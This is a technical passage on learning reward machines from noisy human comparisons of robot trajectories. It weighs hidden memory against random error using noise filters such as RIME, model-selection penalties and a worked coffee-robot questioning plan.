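| Counter | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.62 |
| Counter | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.72 |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% | 0.71 |

Learning reduces random errors only when they are rarer than about 0.25%, and it never reduces the counter's deviations, even when those affect only 0.025% of strings.

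The learner didn't copy the counter well either. At the two higher levels in the table, the original automaton approximated the counter device better than the learned one did. No finite automaton can track an unbounded count, so the learner learned part of the rule and introduced new errors.

#### What this means for hidden memory

Like the counter, hidden memory is a structured deviation because it changes the answers about many related trajectories in a regular way. The results suggest that a learner of this kind won't average away a real preference about mud, even if mud rarely matters. But the algorithm only separates random deviations from regular ones, and errors can be regular too. If a person systematically misreads rug clips, the learner will build that misreading into the machine.

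Even that separation fails at human error rates, since an error rate of 0.2 is 80 times the turning point. Above the turning point, random errors also harmed the learned automaton more than the counter did. At a rate of about 1%, they made it wrong on nearly five times as many strings.

A rough count suggests why the turning point is so low. The original automata averaged about 40 states and 12 labels, so they had nearly 500 transitions. To find where one transition leads, the learner has to pick one state out of 40, which takes at least five yes-or-no answers. That makes about 2,400 answers in total, of which about 24 are wrong at an error rate of 1% and only two or three at 0.1%. Each wrong answer can send a transition to the wrong state. The test strings averaged 99 labels, so about a fifth of them pass through any given transition, and one wrong transition can cause errors on all of those.

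A small machine gives only limited protection against wrong answers. The four-state coffee machine has 16 transitions, and two answers are enough to identify each destination, so 32 answers cover them all. At an error rate of 0.2, about six of those answers are wrong. Each mistake spreads less because trajectories of four or five labels pass through fewer transitions, but six mistakes are still a lot for 16 transitions.

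If the errors are fresh, voting over nineteen answers per comparison can reduce an error rate of 20% to about 0.16%, which is below the turning point. Voting doesn't remove persistent errors, and these reach the turning point on their own if they make up one error in 80. The real share is probably much higher than one in 80, because stable biases accounted for about a third of people's shortfall from ideal performance in the card experiments of Drugowitsch and colleagues. Voting followed by automaton learning is therefore unlikely to remove human error completely.

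Ye and colleagues also tried errors in the input, where the device misread individual labels before answering, much as a person might overlook an event in a clip. The turning point was similar, between 0.1% and 0.5% of answers wrong. They left the study of fresh errors to future work.

#### Growth as a warning sign

The size of the learned automaton gives some warning of random errors. The learner adds a state each time it finds a counterexample, and in the experiments it ran for at most 250 rounds. In runs on automata with 20 to 60 states, the learned automaton averaged 183 states when the error rate was 1% and 67 when it was 0.1%.

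If the answers are correct and the person's memory is finite, the learned machine stops growing once it has all the states it needs. Random persistent errors keep producing counterexamples, because each error is a separate exception. If the machine in the coffee example grows from two states to four and then stays there as new answers arrive, memory is a plausible explanation. If it keeps growing at a steady rate, the answers probably contain errors. This isn't conclusive, because a person who counts rug crossings without limit would also make the machine grow forever.

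Trimming the automaton after learning helps only when errors are rare. Ye and colleagues saved the automaton every ten rounds and returned the smallest saved version that behaved almost like the final one. This removed about a third of the states with little effect on accuracy at error rates of 0.1% and 0.15%, but almost none at 1%.

A last experiment used a device that answered at random only on strings with one particular beginning, all of which the original automaton rejected. The learned automata were slightly closer to the original than to an automaton that accepted all those strings. Similarly, if a person guessed after one confusing history, the learner would mostly not mistake the guessing for a firm preference, although the margin in the experiment was small.

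These experiments also used far more queries than a person would answer. The learner checked each hypothesis by comparing it with the device on random strings, up to about 1,200 in the first round and 36,000 in the last. A person who answers a few hundred comparisons won't expose most of the differences these checks found.

### Noise in rewards and in events

Several reward-machine learners explicitly allow for noise, but not for noise in comparisons. Corazza and colleagues, whose ore-mining task with fluctuating prices appeared earlier, define a stochastic reward machine, which has a probability distribution in place of each fixed reward.

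Of the two methods tested for learning an automaton, the baseline resembles voting. When a trajectory contradicts the current machine, the agent replays it several times and averages the rewards before looking for a new machine. With 20 replays per contradiction, this worked in the mining task, though more slowly than the second method. In a farming task, where the same trajectory rarely came up twice, the baseline got stuck trying to collect just five samples. Replay is easier for trajectory comparisons because a human judge can watch the same clip again on request, but the judge may get bored or remember earlier answers.

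The second method needs no replays, but it has to know in advance how large the noise can be. Call that bound ε. A machine is consistent with a trajectory if every observed reward lies within ε of the reward the machine expects. When a trajectory breaks this condition, the learner goes through two steps:

1. It tries to repair the current machine by shifting its expected rewards, without changing its states or transitions.
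2. If no shift works, it searches for a new machine, starting with one state and adding one at a time until some machine is consistent with all the contradictions so far.

This order also makes sense when the judge is human, because it tries different rewards before adding memory. For the two coffee answers, the first step would look for a value of x, the reward for wiping, that fits both. No value does, so the second step would add a state.

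Whether the learner treats differing rewards as noise or as evidence of memory depends on ε, the bound it assumes on the noise. Suppose delivering coffee earns exactly 10 with clean feet and 4 with muddy ones. If the learner assumes that noise can reach 3, a single expected reward of 7 covers both values, so it doesn't need to track the mud. If it assumes a bound of 2, it has to add a state to record whether the feet are muddy. Corazza and colleagues prove that their method finds the right machine in the limit if the bound is correct and rewards with different averages remain distinguishable despite the noise.

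When a person only chooses between two trajectories, a wrong answer is the opposite of the right one, so it can't be a small deviation. The closest substitute would be a threshold on how strong the preference is. The learner could treat a contradiction as an error when the person calls the preference slight, and consider extra states only when a strong preference contradicts the machine.

#### Uncertain events, certain outcomes

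Another group of learners is designed for reliable rewards but unreliable events. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method for robots with imperfect sensors. It uses ILASP, the same rule-learning program as the penalty method described earlier. In 2026, Parac and colleagues extended Prob-IRM to larger and continuous environments.

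The office example in the Prob-IRM paper shows how misleading a good sensor can be. Two of the grid's 108 cells have coffee machines, and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. Because coffee machines are rare, a signal from this sensor means only a 65% chance that the robot has reached one. Prob-IRM turns such probabilities into training examples by drawing several possible event sequences for each run. If the same sequence comes up often, the learner's penalty for leaving it unexplained is higher.

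In this method, the learner always knows whether the robot finished the task, failed or is still working. The coffee problem is the reverse, because the learner knows which events were in the clip but can't be sure of the person's judgement. The method still directly fits one kind of human error: if a person sometimes overlooks the rug crossing, the learner could treat the person's eyes as the imperfect sensor and sample versions of the clip with and without the crossing.

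With these penalties, the learner tends to treat rare patterns as noise. Parac and colleagues warn that it can lose valid but infrequent behaviour. To prevent this, they generate extra examples from the current machine, so that its existing paths stay in the training data even when the agent stops taking them. This preserves memory already in the machine but doesn't help the learner find new memory. If only 3 of 200 comparisons involve mud, their combined penalty may be too low to justify adding a state. Asking the person more questions about the rare history, or raising the penalty for contradicting answers they have confirmed, can correct for this.

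Unlike learners that assume perfect data, Prob-IRM doesn't search for a new reward machine after a single contradiction. It keeps a probability for each state the machine might be in, and measures the probability the machine assigned to the outcome that occurred. In tests with simulated sensor noise, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines.

### Filters that discard unlikely answers

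Unlike the learners so far, which can add a state, many preference learners have no automaton. They train a neural network to give each step a reward, and some protect the network by removing answers that look wrong. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed the filter that Li and colleagues later tested with errors that depend on the clips.

RIME looks at the probability P that its current reward model gives to the person's answer. The quantity −ln P measures how surprising the answer is: 0.7 for an even chance, 3 for a 5% chance and 6.9 for one in a thousand. RIME keeps an answer if

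−ln P < −ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs,

where ρ is the largest surprise among the answers it trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the surprise, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter. If P is below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the opposite. It ignores the answers in between.

The filter works well when the wrong answers are random. In a simulated button-pressing task with 30% of the answers reversed, RIME succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the learner it builds on. The simulated teacher compared sums of step-by-step rewards, as RIME's model does. Its answers didn't depend on hidden memory, so the tests couldn't measure the effect of filtering out answers that do.

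#### How the filter deletes a preference about mud

Suppose a person answers 100 questions about wiping and never makes a mistake. The person always chooses d in the 97 questions that follow a clean history and w d in the three that follow a muddy one. The person also answers 100 unrelated questions in which the options are nearly tied. RIME's reward model has no memory and its input doesn't include the mud, so it gives wiping the same reward every time.

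At best, this model gives w d a 3% chance on every wiping question, so the three muddy answers have a surprise of 3.5. The near ties have a surprise of 0.7, which sets ρ, and s is about 0.5. The cut-off is about 2.2 at the start of training and 1.2 at the end, so RIME ignores answers with a probability below 11% at first and below 30% later. It ignores all three muddy answers throughout training.

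The next update makes the loss permanent. The remaining 97 answers all favour d, so the model's probability for w d keeps falling. Once it drops below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the three muddy answers, turning the only evidence of the person's memory into evidence against it. All 100 answers in the training data are now against wiping, and the model fits them perfectly.

If half of the wiping questions follow muddy histories instead, the model gives both choices a 50% chance, so no answer is surprising and the filter keeps them all. The filter therefore deletes answers that depend on memory only when they are rare. When they are common, it leaves them in the data without identifying them as such.

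A reward model that reads the whole trajectory could represent the preference about mud, but the filter might still filter out the answers that express it. The filter relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they fit individual exceptions. A preference that shows up in three answers out of 200 looks like an exception early in training, when the network hasn't yet learned what the three have in common.

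The same problem affects how we interpret reported error rates. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function hand-written by experts, and Cheng and colleagues counted these as errors. Some may have reflected real preferences that the expert function left out. RIME did learn to do consecutive backflips from 100 of the students' answers, so the filtered data contained enough agreement for that goal. We don't know whether the students cared about anything else in the clips.

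A learner can keep most of the benefit of such a filter by setting suspicious answers aside instead of deleting or reversing them. It can then check whether they share a history. In the example, all three suspicious answers follow a rug crossing, and none of the other 197 do. A filter that picked three answers at random would produce this match about once in 1.3 million cases. A real search would check many features of the history, which makes a chance match more likely, so the learner should use the match only to choose its next questions. It should repeat the three comparisons, then run a history swap with new clips.

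## Weighing extra states against extra noise within a fixed budget

More than one machine can account for the counts from a history swap. In the earlier example, the person chose d over w d in 16 of 20 answers after c but in only 6 of 20 after r c. The learner can keep the two-state coffee machine and attribute the difference to noise, or use the four-state machine, which also tracks mud and needs less noise but more states. To choose between them, the learner has to measure states and mistakes in the same unit.

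### Scoring 16 of 20 against 6 of 20

The usual measure is the logarithm of the probability that a machine assigns to the answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The two-state machine allows only one probability of choosing d, whatever the history. The best value is 22/40, or 0.55, which gives

22 ln 0.55 + 18 ln 0.45 = −27.5.

The four-state machine allows 0.8 after c and 0.3 after r c, which gives

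16 ln 0.8 + 4 ln 0.2 + 6 ln 0.3 + 14 ln 0.7 = −22.2.

The difference is 5.3 nats, so the four-state machine makes the answers about 200 times as probable. But a larger machine never fits worse, so the learner has to penalize the extra flexibility.

One common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts ½ ln n nats for each parameter fitted to n answers. The four-state machine has one more choice probability here, so its penalty is larger by ½ ln 40, or 1.8 nats. After the penalty, the memory explanation scores 3.5 nats higher.

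The number of parameters can be a poor measure of flexibility, though. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated answers from two theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. When the answers came from the less flexible theory, BIC picked it only 48% of the time, no better than chance. A rule that measured flexibility directly picked it 99% of the time.

That rule is a form of minimum description length, which prefers the model that gives the shortest description of the data. To find the penalty for a model, the learner lists every set of answers the person could have given, takes the highest probability the model can give each one, adds these up and takes the logarithm. A model that can fit many different sets of answers has a large sum. For the swap, the sum is about 8.6 with one choice probability and 39.6 with two, so adding the second probability raises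 the penalty by ln(39.6/8.6), or 1.5 nats. The result is close to BIC because, as Cueva shows, BIC is what remains of this penalty after dropping the terms that stop mattering in large samples.

#### Paying for the wiring

A two-part code accounts for the choice of which events change the machine's state, which neither penalty does. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines the code's length as the number of bits needed to describe the theory plus the number needed to describe the data with the theory's help. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) uses the same sum for learning formal languages and points out that minimising the first part alone produces an over-general model that fits badly.

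For a reward machine, the first part includes a table of transitions, with one entry for each state and label. Two states and four labels need eight entries of one bit each. Four states need 16 entries of two bits each, because each entry must identify one of four states. The larger table therefore adds 24 bits, or 16.6 nats. The larger machine gains only 5.3 nats, so the answers do not yet justify it. Each answer contributes about 0.13 nats to the gain, so it would take about 126 answers in the same proportions to offset the larger table. If the learner also counts the length of the extra choice probability, it needs about 145.

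The same machine can be described in fewer bits. A separate two-state tracker for mud, which switches on at r and off at w, takes only eight more bits. A learner that recorded 20 suspicious events before the swap only needs enough bits to pick from those 20.

| What the learner pays for | Price in nats | Winner after 40 answers | Answers needed at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra choice probability (BIC) | 1.8 | Memory, by 3.5 | 14 |
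| Naming one of 20 suspected events | 3.0 | Memory, by 2.3 | 23 |
| A separate tracker for mud | 5.5 | Noise, by 0.2 | 42 |
| A full table for four states | 16.6 | Noise, by 11.3 | 126 |

#### A price for each overruled answer

Weighted constraint solving, the penalty method of Parac and colleagues, penalizes both mistakes and states. If the two-state machine predicts a preference for d everywhere, it contradicts 18 of the 40 answers: four after c and 14 after r c. The four-state machine contradicts ten, eight fewer, but has two more states. Its total penalty is therefore lower if the penalty per state is less than four times the penalty per contradicted answer.

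A wrong answer is less probable than a right one by a factor of (1 − e)/e, where e is the error rate estimated from repeated comparisons. The penalty for treating an answer as a mistake should therefore be ln((1 − e)/e) nats. This is 2.2 nats at an error rate of 0.1, 1.4 at 0.2 and 0.9 at 0.29. The four-state machine treats eight fewer answers as mistakes, which at an error rate of 0.2 reduces the total penalty by 11.1 nats, about twice the earlier gain of 5.3.

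The gain is larger because the earlier calculation let the two-state machine explain an almost even split by treating d and w d as nearly tied. If repeats of these same comparisons show an error rate of 0.2, they are not near ties, and that explanation is ruled out. The full transition table is then justified after 60 answers instead of 126. If only other comparisons were repeated, the learner should still use 5.3.

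Another approach limits the number of mistakes instead of penalizing each one. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) describes a search for the smallest automaton that contradicts at most K of the given labels. It cites a competition in which K was 10% of the training strings. For the coffee swap, 10% of the 40 answers is four mistakes, and both machines make more than that. A limit based on repeats works better. At an error rate of 0.2, a person makes more than 12 mistakes in 40 answers only 4% of the time, so a limit of 12 accepts the four-state machine and rejects the two-state one.

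Finding the best machine under either scheme can take a lot of computation. In *On minimising automata with errors*, Gawrychowski, Jeż and Maletti (2011) study the related problem of deciding whether some automaton with at most s states differs from a given one on at most m strings, and prove it NP-hard. But the search is usually manageable with four states and a handful of labels.

#### Predicting answers the machine has not seen

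The learner can also drop the penalties and test each machine on held-out answers. For the swap, it can leave out one answer at a time, estimate the choice probabilities from the other 39, and score the prediction. The four-state machine scores 4.1 nats better.

The learner should hold out whole comparisons, including all their repeats. Otherwise a tree-shaped machine that memorises every trajectory can score very well on held-out answers, because the training data contains other answers to the same comparisons.

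Held-out prediction guards against overfitting, but it reveals little about how many different sets of answers a machine could have fit. In Cueva's simulations, it picked the less flexible theory only 68% of the time when that theory was true. The held-out score is also too optimistic if the learner tried hundreds of machines and kept the one that scored best, and only new answers can correct it.

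### What should set the penalty

The penalty for extra states expresses a prior belief. Penalizing the mud states by 16.6 nats means assuming, before the first answer, that this four-state machine is about 17 million (2²⁴) times less likely than the two-state one. That is sensible if the learner found the machine by searching all 4.3 billion possible four-state tables, since some of them will fit accidental patterns, but much too harsh if the learner suspected mud in advance and ran a swap to test it.

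When the learner suspects a specific form of memory in advance, the penalty for adding it should reflect how often such suspicions turn out to be right. If all values of the choice probabilities are treated as equally likely a priori, the 40 answers favor memory by a Bayes factor of 56. This raises the probability of memory from 10% to 86%, or from 0.1% to 5%, depending on the prior.

The odds of 56 to 1 equal 4.0 nats, less than the raw gain of 5.3 nats. The difference is a penalty built into Bayesian comparison. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains that it arises because a broad prior spreads its weight over many parameter values that fit poorly.

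The penalty should not include the loss from acting on the wrong diagnosis, because that loss affects what the robot should do, not which diagnosis is true. With the returns used so far, failing to wipe muddy feet loses 5 if the person minds mud, while wiping them needlessly loses 1. The robot should therefore wipe after a rug crossing whenever the probability of memory is above one in six, even if the learner hasn't settled on a diagnosis.

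An experiment by Early and colleagues gives some idea of how these losses compare when the memory is real. They trained models to predict the returns of whole trajectories in their four navigation tasks (Timer, Moving, Key and Charger), and swapped a growing share of the return labels between trajectories, from none to half. In general, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before their best memory model did as badly as a memoryless model trained on clean labels. The exception was predicting individual rewards in the Timer task.

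Leaving out real memory therefore did about as much harm as a lot of noise. But the experiment doesn't justify a low penalty everywhere. Early and colleagues built every task to require memory, so they could not measure the harm of modeling memory where there is none. The labels were also numerical returns, not choices. Swapping two returns can change them a little or a lot, whereas a mistaken choice always reverses the right one, so 30% swapped labels do not correspond to an error rate of 0.3.

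No penalty on extra states can separate memory from errors that follow a rule, like the structured deviations in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. Given enough answers, extra states will improve the fit to such errors by more than the penalty, however large it is.

### How much is left to explain

Before adding states, the learner should check whether the small machine is missing anything predictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model's improvement over a naive guess with the largest improvement possible:

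completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

An accuracy of 55% is impressive when predicting a stock price but poor when predicting a planet's position, because the best achievable accuracy is much higher for the planet. One way to estimate that limit is to find the best prediction for each distinct question, which requires many answers per question.

With human comparisons, pairs of repeated answers are enough. If a person chooses d with probability p, the lowest possible squared error is p(1 − p) on average, which is half the chance that two answers disagree. A coin-flip guess has a squared error of 0.25. So if D is the disagreement rate on repeats of the comparisons being scored,

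completeness = (0.25 − the machine's squared error) / (0.25 − D/2).

In the coffee swap, the two-state machine predicts d with probability 0.55 and has a squared error of 0.2475. If the person's true probabilities of choosing d are 0.8 after one history and 0.3 after the other, repeats disagree 37% of the time, the lowest possible error is 0.185, and the two-state machine is only 4% complete. If the person instead chooses d with probability 0.55 after either history, repeats disagree 49.5% of the time and the machine is 100% complete, although it predicts no better than before. Single answers could not have revealed this difference, for the reason Johnson and colleagues give for collecting pairs.

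Repeats of the same clips give the limit for a model that uses everything the person can see. Different clips with the same event labels give the limit for a reward machine, which receives only the labels. If agreement is much higher for the same clips than for different clips with the same labels, the learner should look for a missing label before it adds a state. Persistent errors also raise agreement, so a low completeness score doesn't prove that the remaining pattern is a preference.

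#### Could the larger machine have fitted anything?

High completeness means little if a model would have fitted any answers equally well. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) test for this by generating random data sets that obey a few basic rules, fitting the model to each one and dividing its error by the error of a naive guess. The average ratio is the model's restrictiveness. A score of 0 means the model fits every data set perfectly, and a score near 1 means it barely improves on the naive guess.

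One example is cumulative prospect theory, a popular account of choices under risk. With three parameters, it was 95% complete on real valuations of gambles, but its restrictiveness was only 0.29. It was therefore also about 71% complete on random valuations that merely ranked better gambles higher, which means much of its success came from flexibility.

For history swaps, suppose a random rule decides, for each of H different histories with coffee in hand, whether the person prefers d or w d. If the machine sends these histories to g different states, its restrictiveness under squared error is 1 − g/H.

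| Machine | 2 histories | 12 histories |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, coffee only | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Four states, coffee and mud | 0 | 0.83 |
| Tree with a state for every history | 0 | 0 |

With only c and r c, the four-state machine could have fitted any pair of preferences, so its good fit to the swap only weakly supports its account of mud. Six clean and six muddy histories would give it many chances to fail, so confirmation should use new histories, not just more answers about the old ones.

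The formula assumes that the learner fixed the machine's wiring in advance. If the learner searched for the wiring, it should repeat the whole search on random answers. For example, if it tries 20 swaps on coin-flip answers, with 20 answers per history, the largest gain exceeds about 4.5 nats in 5% of trials. A gain of 5.3 nats narrowly passes that test.

Completeness and restrictiveness can rank machines differently, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave it to the analyst to combine them. One practical solution is to fix the larger machine's predictions before collecting the final answers. Einsiedler evaluates economic theories in a similar way, using parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness under this test, while a theory based on disappointment kept 3%. A mud state that predicts well only after refitting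 is suspect for the same reason.

### Spending 200 answers

Suppose an earlier session left the learner with a two-state machine and three contradictions, each pointing to a different event in the history. The learner can now collect 200 more answers. At the pace of the *FARPLS* participants, this would take about 40 minutes, which the learner can split between two days.

| Answers | Use |
|---|---|
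| 40 | Repeats: 28 randomly chosen earlier comparisons once each, and the three contradictions four times each |
| 60 | Three suspected histories: ten answers with the event and ten without it for each |
| 60 | Confirmation of the strongest suspect on new trajectories |
| 40 | Reserve |

The 28 random repeats give only a rough error rate. If the true rate is 0.2, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a careful person from one who is close to guessing. The four new answers to each contradiction are more informative. At an error rate of 0.2, four answers that all repeat the contradiction favour a real preference over a fresh slip by 256 to 1.

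The learner uses the next 60 answers to screen the suspects. It keeps a suspect if the number of d choices out of ten differs by at least four between the two histories. If the event moves the chance of choosing d from 0.8 to 0.2, the learner keeps the suspect 91% of the time. If the chance is 0.8 under both histories, it keeps the suspect about 5% of the time.

Focusing questions on specific candidates for the hidden memory matters most when there are few answers. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, targeted questions had their largest advantage, up to 30.8%, when few were asked, although those questions were about features, not memory.

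Before the confirmation, the learner writes down both machines' predictions. It then asks about six histories with the event and six without it, using five new clips of each, which gives 30 answers on each side. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, there is a 95% chance that both majorities will reach 20 of 30. On each side, coin flips would produce a predicted majority that large only 5% of the time. If two suspects pass the screen, the learner should confirm the stronger one first and use the reserve for the other.

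#### When to stop

- **After the repeats:** stop if the estimated error rate is 0.35 or more. A single swap would then need about 43 answers per history, so improving the clips or the question is a better use of the person's time.
- **After the screen:** stop if no suspect passes. The learner can then put the contradictions down to error, unless the person kept repeating one of them.
- **During the confirmation:** stop if the smaller machine's predictions lead by 4.6 nats, or 100 to 1. If the larger machine leads by that much, the event matters, but the learner should finish the 60 answers to see whether the preference reverses.
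- **In reserve:** ask a question only if some possible answer would change what the learner does.

The learner can check the score after every answer without inflating the risk of a false alarm. If the smaller machine's written predictions are correct, the chance that the larger one ever takes a 100-to-1 lead is at most 1%. This guarantee fails if the learner adjusts either machine along the way. The guarantee doesn't cover the majorities, so the learner should check them only once, at the end.

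#### From evidence to action

| Verdict | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Error | New answers reverse the contradictions, and no suspect passes the screen or the smaller machine wins the confirmation | Keep the smaller machine, overrule the contradictions and take the error rate from the repeats |
| Memory | The contradictions recur, the preference reverses on new trajectories, and the error rate is below about 0.1 | Add the state and keep the contradicting answers |
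| Both | The preference reverses on new trajectories, but the error rate is 0.1 or more | Add the state and keep the error rate; add nothing further while the remaining mistakes are about as common as the repeats predict |
| Undecided | The winner depends on the penalty, one majority is unconvincing, or a rival cause remains | Keep both machines, let the costs decide how the robot acts, and ask the person for a reason |

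Concluding that the cause is hidden memory, or both memory and inconsistency, also depends on the controls for rival causes, such as a missing label or a misleading camera angle. The learner can use the reserve to run these controls.

When the verdict is "undecided", the earlier calculation still applies, and the robot should wipe its feet after crossing a rug if the probability of memory is above one in six. The learner then keeps the mud state provisionally and builds nothing else on it until there is more evidence.

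### An illustrative run

This run uses invented answers to show how the plan works. The three suspects are a rug crossing, an earlier delivery and an earlier wipe. In each case the person originally chose w d where the two-state machine predicted d.

Of the 28 random repeats, nine disagree with the original answer. The disagreement rate is 0.32 and the estimated error rate is 0.20. The other answers from the first two stages are as follows:

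| Suspected event | New answers repeating the contradiction | d chosen without the event | d chosen with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug crossing | 4 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Earlier delivery | 2 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Earlier wipe | 1 of 4 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Only the rug crossing passes the screen. The learner now fixes its predictions. The smaller machine predicts d with probability 0.55 after every history, and the larger one predicts it with probability 0.8 after clean histories and 0.3 after muddy ones.

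After 33 confirmation answers, the person has chosen d in 14 of 17 clean cases and 5 of 16 muddy ones. The larger machine leads by 4.64 nats, just past the threshold, so the rug makes a difference. But coin flips would produce 11 or more choices of w d in 16 about 10% of the time, so the learner can't yet be confident that the preference reverses, and it continues to 60 answers.

The final counts are 24 of 30 for d after clean histories and 9 of 30 after muddy ones, so the majorities are 24 and 21, both past the mark of 20. The larger machine leads by 8.0 nats, or about 2,800 to 1, and the learner fitted nothing to these 60 answers. Even with a prior probability of 10%, the odds in favor of memory are now more than 300 to 1. A learner that applied the full 16.6-nat penalty for the transition table would still reject the mud state, but that penalty is suited to a blind search rather than a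 test of a state the learner had named beforehand.

The larger machine also captures 73% of what is predictable in the confirmation answers, while the smaller machine captures 3%. The limit of what is predictable was estimated from the 28 random repeats. These figures are rough because the repeats came from other comparisons.

The larger machine still gets 15 of the 60 answers wrong. An error rate of 0.2 predicts 12, give or take three, so the remaining mistakes are no reason to add another state. The person chose w d in three or four of the five answers about each muddy history, so no single history accounts for the result.

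The learner uses 20 answers from the reserve for controls. When the person knows the rug is dry, they choose d in 8 of 10 cases. When the rug is muddy but the robot's feet are out of view, they choose w d in 7 of 10. The samples are small, but they suggest that the person is responding to the mud and remembers the crossing.

The verdict is "both". The learner adds the mud state, keeps an error rate of 0.2 and leaves the last 20 questions unasked.
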